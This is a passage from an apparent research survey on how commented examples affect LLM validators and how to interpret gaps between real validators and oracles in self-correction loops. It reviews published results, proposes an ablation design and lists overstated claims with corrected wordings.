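Most of the evidence comes from models answering questions rather than judging drafts. *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (Lampinen et al., 2022) added explanations to examples from 40 difficult tasks. The controls included scrambled explanations, true but irrelevant statements, and explanations from other examples. The real explanations did better than these controls, but only large models benefited. Tuning the explanations by hand on a small validation set made the gains considerably larger, so a fair ablation needs to tune all its arms with equal effort.

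*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) found small to moderate gains for three models and larger ones for text-davinci-002.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ran similar controls on four newer models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt had six examples, taken from questions the model had answered wrongly without examples. The explanations came from people, the model itself or another model.

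For each task, the table uses the best source of explanations among the runs that selected examples by an automatic score of how well the model's own explanations reflected its behaviour. The scores are averages over the four models, and those for swapped explanations are calculated from the published differences.

| Task and source of explanations | Answers only (%) | Matching explanations (%) | Swapped explanations (%) | No examples, model asked to reason (%) |
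|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (SNARKS), o3-mini | 58.7 | 81.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| True-or-false expressions, GPT-4o-mini | 67.1 | 92.6 | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| Causal judgement, o3-mini | 61.9 | 63.4 | 56.0 | 64.8 |
| Sentence relations (e-SNLI), people | 72.4 | 76.2 | 65.6 | 59.1 |
| Commonsense (ECQA), people | 79.1 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K, the model itself | 72.4 | 76.3 | 74.1 | 80.9 |

Matching explanations scored higher than swapped ones on every task except ECQA, where the scores were almost the same. The link between an example and its explanation therefore usually matters. On e-SNLI and causal judgement, swapped explanations did worse than no explanations, so part of the gap between matching and swapped explanations on those tasks comes from the harm done by swapping.

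The last column suggests another reason for the gains. Examples with explanations prompt the model to write its own explanation, which can help it answer. On SNARKS, examples with swapped explanations scored 16.8 points higher than examples with answers alone, but only 0.3 points higher than a simple request to reason. On GSM8K, that request scored higher than every kind of example. To control for this effect in a validator experiment, researchers should have the validator explain its verdict in every arm, including the one without examples.

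The answers-only prompts used randomly chosen examples, so small differences from that column mean little. The test sets were also small, with 168 to 310 questions each.

Dhaini and colleagues also took questions that a model had got wrong and compared the explanations it had written for its wrong answers with those it wrote after seeing the correct answers. The explanations based on the correct answers were more useful on average.

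### CriticBench on judging and revising

*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how examples affect judging and revising. The benchmark contains about 3,800 answers by eight models to questions from 15 datasets, and 48.4% of the answers are correct. The judging score is the F1 for finding wrong answers, and the revision score is the percentage of final answers that are correct. The table shows five of the models.

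| Model | Judging, no examples | Judging, examples | Revision, no examples | Revision, examples | Revision, examples and oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 56.7 | 70.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.9 | 59.9 | 44.7 | 51.2 | 61.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70B chat | 67.6 | 59.9 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 55.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B instruct | 33.4 | 53.7 | 41.9 | 51.3 | 56.4 |
| Vicuna-33B | 24.0 | 51.8 | 39.3 | 42.6 | 52.3 |

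Lin and colleagues conclude that examples are always the better choice, but their results support this only for revision, where examples helped all ten models tested both ways. For judging, five of the ten scored higher with a verdict-only prompt and no examples than with examples. When the prompt without examples also called for an analysis, nine of the ten scored higher with examples.

A high F1 score does not necessarily mean that the validator judges answers well here. Since 51.6% of the answers are wrong, a validator that rejected everything would have an F1 score of about 68 on the whole set, nearly the same as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B without examples. If examples taught such a model to accept more correct answers, its F1 score could fall while the loop improved.

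The revision gains may come partly from better judging, because the revision prompt included the model's own critique. To separate better judging from better revising, an experiment can put examples in the validator's prompt, the reviser's prompt, both or neither. Examples in the validator's prompt should mainly affect which drafts it rejects, while those in the reviser's prompt should affect the repair rate and the share of wrongly rejected drafts that stay correct. This test needs separate conversations for validation and revision, even if one model does both, because otherwise the reviser would also see the validator's examples.

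### Choosing and arranging the examples

The ratio of accepted to rejected drafts in the examples may influence how often the validator rejects. If every example contains an error, the validator may look for one in every draft. Tang and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in their training data, and the same ratio is a sensible default for a prompt. The ratio needn't match the generator's accuracy, but it has to stay the same in every arm that has examples. A study of the ratio's effect should vary it as a separate factor.

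A judge's strictness can change with almost no effect on its accuracy. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, 81.3% of the mistakes made with the shortest prompt were wrong acceptances, compared with 52.4% for the longest. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 mistakes on 600 answers. With the shortest prompt, about 17 of these would be wrong acceptances and four wrong rejections. With the longest, about 11 would be wrong acceptances and ten wrong rejections. A reviser that often spoils correct drafts would therefore do much more damage with the longest prompt. That prompt added detailed instructions and a reasoning procedure as well as more examples, so the study doesn't show which of them made the judges stricter.

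The order of the examples is another source of variation, since several rejections just before the test item may make another rejection more likely. Six examples have 720 possible orders, too many to test, but researchers can draw four or five orders at random, use the same ones in every arm and average the results. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) is a useful precedent for controlling the examples themselves, as it fixed each list once and reused it word for word across methods and models.

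Examples must not include test items or near copies of them. Benchmarks often contain the same problem with different names or numbers, and a comment on one version can reveal the method for the other. Dhaini and colleagues drew their examples from the test data and excluded them from scoring. This prevents direct overlap, but arms with different examples are scored on slightly different test sets. Taking the examples from a separate set keeps the test set the same for every arm.

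### Do examples help reasoning models?

Recent evidence on the effect of examples is mixed. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning on altered versions of real-world situations, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules. This shows that examples can reduce accuracy, but it is little evidence about harder tasks, because a score of 100% left no room for examples to help.

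Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were all reasoning models, and changing the prompt moved their accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. But they all had the reference answer. Validating without one is harder, and examples might matter more there.

Examples can still help strong models that do little or no reasoning before they answer. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three closed models on predicting positions in a graph, with reasoning switched off or set to low. All three benefited from examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32. A developer who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore need examples that would be unnecessary with reasoning on.

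The effect also depends on the task. Across the models in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), examples raised accuracy by an average of 23.9 points on news and only 3.4 on legal text. Llama 3.3 70B did worse on both tasks when given examples.

None of these studies tested commented examples in the prompt of a reasoning model that validates drafts without a reference. Until a study does, every experiment with such a validator should include an arm with no examples. This arm also takes the least compute because its prompt is the shortest.

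### A specimen set of conditions

This imaginary experiment tests how calculator results and commented examples affect a validator for grade-school maths problems. Arms B to I and the oracle start from the same saved drafts as arm A and allow one revision. The validator always explains its verdict, and the reviser receives the explanation after every rejection. Arms with examples use the same three accepted and three rejected drafts, in the same four random orders. The table does not cross every factor, so finding out whether comments help more without the calculator, for example, would need a factorial design.

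| Arm | Context for the verdict | Examples | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No validator | None | – | This is the score of the saved drafts |
| B | Question and draft | None | A | The basic loop |
| C | Question, draft and calculator results | None | B | Calculator results |
| D | Same as C | Verdicts only | C | Other drafts and their labels |
| E | Same as C | Matching comments, written with the answers | D | Comments, including their length |
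| F | Same as C | Filler of equal length | E | The content of the comments |
| G | Same as C | Swapped comments | E and F | The match between comment and example, and any harm from a wrong comment |
| H | Same as C | Comments by a writer that knew the verdicts but not the answers | E | Access to the answers when writing comments |
| I | Same as C | E's examples, in the reviser's prompt only | C and E | Examples for the reviser, and their placement |
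| J | No validator; the generator has the calculator and E's examples, and a majority vote uses as many tokens as E | E's examples, in the generator's prompt | E | Whether the loop beats giving the generator the same help |
| Oracle (reference only) | Answer key for the verdict; same explanation prompt as E | Same as E | A | Headroom with this reviser and these explanations |

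## Interpreting the gap between a real validator and the oracle

A finished experiment has three scores: one without correction, one with the real validator and one with the oracle. The simplest way to compare them is to express the real gain as a share of the oracle's gain:

share of headroom captured = (real − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, using GPT-4 as the validator raised Gemma-7B's score by 6.2 points, or 56% of the 11.1 points gained with the oracle. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the same ratio, under the name oracle-gap recovery, for systems that choose among several sampled answers. A large gap with a low share means the selector is the weak point, whereas a high share means further progress needs better candidate answers. In a self-correction loop, the ratio helps show whether to improve the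 validator or the reviser.

### A small headroom makes the share unstable

In Huang and colleagues' run with labels, GPT-4's headroom on GSM8K was two percentage points, or four questions out of 200. Each question a real validator gains or loses therefore changes its share of that headroom by 25 points. A validator that gained three questions would capture 75% and one that gained two would capture 50%, but 200 questions are far too few to tell them apart. The oracle's gain is just as uncertain. If GPT-4 had repaired six of its nine errors instead of four, a validator that gained three questions would have captured 50%. With Gemma-7B, the headroom was about 146 questions, so one question changes the share by only 0.7 points.

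The share of the oracle's gain is almost meaningless when self-correction lowers accuracy. Without labels, GPT-4 ended with 178 correct answers, 13 fewer than it started with. The oracle gained four questions, so the share is −325%. If the oracle had gained eight, the same loss would give a share of −163%. Reporting a loss in questions or percentage points is clearer.

Even when the validator helps, papers should report all three scores as counts. They should also report a paired bootstrap interval for the share of headroom recovered, resampling the same questions for all three conditions. If some resampled test sets have almost no headroom, the interval will be very wide, and it is better to leave the share out.

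### Dividing the gap among its causes

When the share is 56%, the other 44% may have several causes. The validator may have missed errors, rejected correct drafts (false alarms) or written poor messages. The reviser also cannot fix some errors, even with the oracle's help. Researchers can separate these causes by replacing one part at a time with ground truth and rerunning the round on the same saved drafts.

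In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, one round with an imperfect validator raised the number of correct answers from 760 to 772. The reviser repaired 27 of the 144 wrong drafts that the validator rejected but spoiled 15 correct drafts that the validator had also rejected. The formula for that example treats message quality as fixed. Suppose that correct explanations would raise the repair rate from 19% to 35%.

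| What ground truth replaces | Correct answers after one round | Gain over the row above | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 772 | – | – |
| Verdicts on correct drafts | 787 | 15 | False alarms |
| Verdicts on wrong drafts as well | 806 | 19 | Missed errors |
| Messages as well | 844 | 38 | Poor messages |
| Revision as well | 1,000 | 156 | Poor revision |

The order of the replacements affects how much each one adds. If the messages improve first, only the 144 rejected drafts benefit, and the gain is 23 questions instead of 38. Catching the missed errors then adds 34 questions instead of 19, because each newly caught error comes with a better explanation. A paper can report both orders or their averages, which are 26.5 questions for missed errors and 30.5 for messages. The 15 questions lost to false alarms are the same in either order because they come from different drafts.

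Replacing the verdicts on wrong drafts is hard in practice because the validator accepted 96 of these drafts and so wrote no messages about them. Researchers can tell it that each draft is wrong and ask for an explanation, but a model that missed an error may explain it badly. Some of the harm done by poor messages will then be attributed to missed errors. The opposite can happen when whoever writes the correct messages has the answer key, because any leakage will exaggerate the benefit of better messages.

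The last row needs no experiment, because replacing the revision with ground truth makes every answer correct. It counts the errors that remain after the reviser receives a correct verdict and a correct explanation. As in *Feedback Friction*, this count alone cannot show whether the reviser ignored the explanation or tried to follow it and failed.

### Why the oracle's score is not a strict upper bound

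An ideal decision-maker cannot do worse by learning more, because it can always ignore the new information. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) proves a version of this for routers, programs that send each question to one of several models. The best possible router with extra information does at least as well, on average, as the best fixed choice of model.

Language models do not have this guarantee. A wrong draft in the prompt can lead a model away from an answer it would have found alone. In one CriticBench condition, for example, models revised only the answers that the key marked as wrong, most of which came from other models. GPT-3.5 ended with 61.2% correct, compared with 62.7% when it answered the questions itself.

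The comparison is more damaging than the 1.5-point difference suggests, because the oracle had already prevented changes to the 48.4% of answers that were correct. If GPT-3.5 had ignored every wrong answer and started again, it would have scored at least 62.7%, because every question it could answer directly would have ended up with either the correct original answer or its own correct answer. Unless the difference between the two prompts explains the result, seeing the wrong answers or critiquing them must have lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy.

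Mixtral-8×7B showed the same pattern, scoring 56.2% after oracle-guided correction and 58.4% when answering directly. The paper's text extends the finding to all the more advanced models, from LLaMA-2-70B to GPT-4, but its results table does not fully support this. GPT-4 and the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B both scored higher with the oracle than when answering directly (74.8% against 74.3%, and 55.7% against 51.5%). The result shows that correct verdicts can fail to help, but the models are too old to show how often this happens today.

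An oracle's score can also underestimate the ceiling because another set-up would do better. In Ray and Goyal's text adventures, the game engine checked every plan perfectly in all conditions, yet Qwen won 14 of 50 games with the raw error message and 36 with a list of valid commands. An experimenter who had tested only the raw error message might have taken 28% as the ceiling. A different reviser or a larger budget can also raise the score, so a real validator can outscore an oracle if the rest of its loop is better.

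### Headroom depends on what the system may do

Alzahrani (2026, *Verify Claims, Not Scores*) measured how much the choice of oracle can matter. The study tested an investment agent, which contains no language model, in a simulated market that switches between three hidden regimes (bull, stagnation and crisis). The simulation records the true regime, so one can build oracles with access to it.

The score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its volatility. The agent scored 0.56. Four reference policies, with the same trading limits and costs, scored as follows:

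| Policy | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Best fixed mix of two standard portfolios, with no knowledge of the regime | 0.78 |
| Switching between those two portfolios, with the regime known | 0.84 |
| A separate set of weights for each regime, with the regime known | 1.06 |
| The best sequence of weights, worked out afterwards | 1.28 |

Knowing the regime added 0.07 ± 0.08 (95% interval) to the fixed mix's score when there were only two portfolios to choose from, and 0.28 ± 0.08 with separate weights for each regime. An experimenter who had tested only the two-portfolio version might have concluded that knowing the regime barely helps.

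The result also depends on the metric. A higher Sharpe ratio can come with larger losses along the way, so Alzahrani also compared each policy with a fixed mix that had the same maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak). The oracle that switches between two portfolios beat its matched mix by 0.18. The agent trailed its matched mix by only 0.04, whereas it trailed the best fixed mix by 0.22 on Sharpe ratio alone.

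The headroom measured in a self-correction loop depends partly on the feedback the oracle can give. It may be small when the oracle can only accept or reject an answer, but large on the same task when the oracle can also point to the faulty step. A headroom figure should therefore come with the information the oracle had, the actions it could take and the metric.

### When a perfect replacement changes nothing

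Alzahrani also replaced parts of the agent with perfect versions. The agent estimates the regime, generates possible future returns for that regime, and then chooses a portfolio. Its regime estimates were poor, but replacing them with the true regime changed the Sharpe ratio by only 0.041 ± 0.153.

Alzahrani classes the result as unresolved because the generator, the component that produces the possible returns, reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between bull markets and crises. The result therefore does not show that estimating the regime is unimportant. Better estimates might help once the generator works, but testing this would require improving both parts together, which the study did not do.

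Bypassing the generator raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.465 to 1.141. In that experiment, the oracle with separate weights for each regime scored 1.023, so the change recovered 121% of the gap. The agent could exceed the oracle because the oracle was a reference policy that knew the regime perfectly but chose its weights by a simpler method than the agent did.

In self-correction, a weak reviser can mask the benefit of a better validator. Oracle feedback raised Gemma-7B's score by only 1.4 points before Zhang and colleagues trained the model to revise, and by 11.1 points afterward. Testing only the untrained reviser would have suggested that better validators help little.

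Two repairs may also help more together than separately. In another of Alzahrani's experiments, correcting the generator's average returns added 0.020 ± 0.206 to the Sharpe ratio, correcting its scenarios added 0.079 ± 0.066, and correcting both added 0.221 ± 0.160. With only six simulated runs per condition, the extra benefit of the combination could be due to chance.

### Supplying correct annotations one stage at a time

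Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, applied the replacement method to language models. Their task is to answer questions from documents that may contradict each other or contain too little evidence. The model judges each document, classifies the conflict between them, and then writes an answer or refuses. In separate runs, the team added the correct conflict label, the correct notes on each document, or both to the prompt.

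In models trained on this procedure, each annotation mainly affected the stage it was meant to help. The document notes improved every measure of grounding (whether the documents support the answer) and citation (whether the answer cites them). The conflict label raised the score for handling the conflict properly by an average of 0.013. Neither annotation changed the accuracy of the decision to answer or refuse by more than 0.004 on average, but that accuracy was already between 92.7% and 97.6%.

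The gain of 0.013 is weak evidence. It is smaller than the ±0.034 that the team treats as noise for a single configuration. It was positive in eight of nine configurations (*p* = 0.039), but those configurations all used the same 736 questions, so they are not independent tests. The language models that assigned this score also agreed only moderately with people.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the stages are separable, because the effect of supplying both annotations differed from the sum of their separate effects by at most 0.010. That difference is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but almost as large as the whole effect of the conflict label.

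The results for untrained models are more useful for interpreting oracles. The annotations lowered most of these models' scores, and the conflict label reduced grounding by 0.238 even though it described the documents correctly. A researcher who tested only untrained models might have concluded that conflict labels were harmful, while testing only trained models would not have revealed that the labels can lower scores without training.

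### A live oracle and the best result afterwards

Some papers use hindsight selection to calculate an oracle score. After every run has finished, they count a question as solved if any of the answers was correct. A live oracle gives its verdict during the run, for example by rejecting a draft, and the system then has to use that verdict.

Hindsight selection counts lucky guesses as successes. Four independent guesses on a question with four options are each right 25% of the time, but at least one of them is right 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, of the time. The guesses contain no knowledge that a better selector could use. A live oracle that stops at the first correct answer benefits from luck in the same way, so it needs a guessing baseline. But a real validator can at least replace the live oracle, because both make the same decision at the same point.

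Timing matters especially for routers. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) points out that a router chooses a model before seeing its response, while a hindsight oracle chooses after seeing every model's response. Even the best possible router may therefore be unable to reach the hindsight score. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* proves that no choice based on information available before the models respond can beat the hindsight score on average.

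*FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 10,198 multiple-choice finance exam questions. GPT-4o answered each question directly, then with retrieved formulas and functions, and then with a wider selection of functions. Its direct answers were right 69.37% of the time. Choosing the best of the three answers afterwards would have added 7.46 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1, the gain would have been 7.25 points.

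Lucky guesses probably account for much of this. About a quarter of the questions refer to a table, case description or other material missing from the dataset. The published figures imply that hindsight selection gained about 15.8 points for GPT-4o on these incomplete questions but only 4.7 on the complete ones, and about 17.6 and 3.8 points for DeepSeek-R1. More than half of each model's total gain therefore came from questions that it often could not have worked out. The exams have three or four options per question, and three independent guesses among three options include the right answer 70% of the time.

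A real validator achieved none of the oracle's gain. When the two answers with retrieved functions disagreed, the validator, GPT-4o, compared them and chose one. Relative to direct answering, this repaired 484 errors but lost 530 correct answers, lowering the final score by 0.45 points. However, comparing the validator with the hindsight oracle is unfair to the validator, because only the oracle could also choose the direct answer.

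The team also trained a simple program to decide when to try retrieval. Its input included the direct answer but not the answer with retrieval, so it had to decide in advance. On 5,088 questions not used in its training, it raised accuracy from 70.83% to 71.23%, a net gain of 20 correct answers (*p* = 0.045). The gain is small, but a deployed system could achieve it.

### Removing luck from a hindsight score

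With several samples per question, researchers can use half to choose the best option and the other half to score it. A lucky answer in the first half then does not raise the score unless the model can repeat it. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) uses this method with 16 responses per question, eight for choosing and eight for scoring.

Using the same samples to make an oracle's choices and to score them can substantially inflate its measured gain. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examines majority votes by small models on hard science problems. An oracle that picked the best number of votes for each problem appeared to add 14 points for a Qwen model and 17 for a Llama model. After correcting for the reused samples, the paper estimates a reachable gain of about 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

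Using a single sample per model makes the estimate unstable as well as too generous. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the best single model scored 96.13%, while the hindsight oracle scored from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which sample the researchers kept from each of three models. The apparent headroom therefore ranged from 1.3 to 2.5 points, so any share calculated from it could vary by almost a factor of two.

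### Hindsight over time

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) compared stopping points chosen in hindsight with those chosen by a live rule, during training rather than revision. Qwen-2.5-7B practised programming in ten successive stages of up to 20 steps. Its success rate usually rose and then fell within a stage, so stopping at the right moment could be valuable.

| Method | Success rate (%) |
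|---|---|
| Ordinary training, measured at the end | 11.8 |
| Early stopping, run live | 22.2 |
| Early stopping, simulated on the ordinary runs | 34.2 |
| Best step of the ordinary runs, chosen afterwards | 37.8 |

The simulation stopped each stage after three declines in a row. Lin argues that the result is a fair upper bound for a live rule because the simulation used only information available at the time. But its score was the highest success rate before the stop, which favours lucky measurements. The simulation also could not show how stopping early would change the later stages.

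The live rule finished 12 points lower than the simulation. Part of the difference may be chance, because the live average covers only three runs and has an interval from 14.1% to 28.0%. The rules also differed slightly. The live version ran each stage for three more steps than the previous stage had needed to reach its peak.

The share of the gap that the live rule closed depends heavily on the reference score. The rule closed 46% of the gap between ordinary training and the simulation, and 40% of the gap between ordinary training and the best step chosen afterwards from the ordinary runs, which scored 37.8%. The best step in the live runs scored 49.0%, so the hindsight score from the ordinary runs was not an upper bound for the live runs. Measured against 49.0%, the rule closed only 28% of the gap.

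### A stronger supervisor is not an oracle

A stronger model can be a poor substitute for the oracle when no answer key is available. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen (2026) had one model comment on each step of another model's solution for up to four rounds. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma 4 31B supervised GPT-OSS 20B. Alone, Gemma scored 80.0% and GPT-OSS scored 70.0%. The loop's best score was 36.3%, which is 33.7 points lower than GPT-OSS scored without supervision.

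Chen's explanation is that many programming errors appear only when the code runs, so a supervisor that only reads the code cannot see them. This is plausible, and it illustrates the difference between solving a problem and judging someone else's solution. With the same pair, the loop raised GPT-OSS 20B's AIME score from 11.7% to 70.0%.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.90 between the supervisor's advantage and the gain from the loop, but the eleven pairings in its results give 0.64. Leaving out the two pairings in which a model supervised itself at a higher reasoning setting raises the figure to 0.90. Even then, two AIME pairings with advantages of more than 66 points strongly influence the result, since every other advantage is below 13.

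Some of the single-model scores also look unreliable. GPT-5.4 Nano scored 26.7% on AIME by itself but 88.9% with a majority vote of five. If the samples were independent and the model was right 26.7% of the time, the vote should be right on at most about half of the questions, even if no two wrong answers matched. The two scores probably come from different conditions, or the single answers lost marks for formatting. If the programming scores have a similar problem, the true loss on LiveCodeBench could be much smaller than 33.7 points.

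All the results come from single runs, and the best number of rounds was chosen afterwards, which favours the loop. The numbers of correct and wrong drafts that a strong model accepts are a better guide to whether it is a good validator than its own test score.

### Claims that go too far

The sentences on the left are typical of how papers describe an oracle gap. Those on the right keep to what the experiment measured.

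| Too strong | Corrected |
|---|---|
| "Our validator achieves 75% of the possible improvement." | "On 200 questions, the validator gained three correct answers and the oracle gained four." |
| "No validator could raise accuracy above 80.6%." | "With this reviser, these messages and one round of revision, the oracle reached 80.6%." |
| "Perfect verdicts did not help, so error detection is not the problem." | "Perfect verdicts did not help this reviser. We have not tested whether they would help one that makes better use of feedback." |
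| "Missed errors cost us 19 questions." | "Catching every error added 19 correct answers with the validator's own messages and 34 with correct messages." |
| "Perfect selection would add 7.46 points." | "On 7.46% of the questions, the direct answer was wrong but at least one other answer was right. Some of these were probably lucky guesses." |
| "A stronger model gives better feedback." | "The supervisor solved more problems than the generator, but the loop scored lower than the generator alone." |
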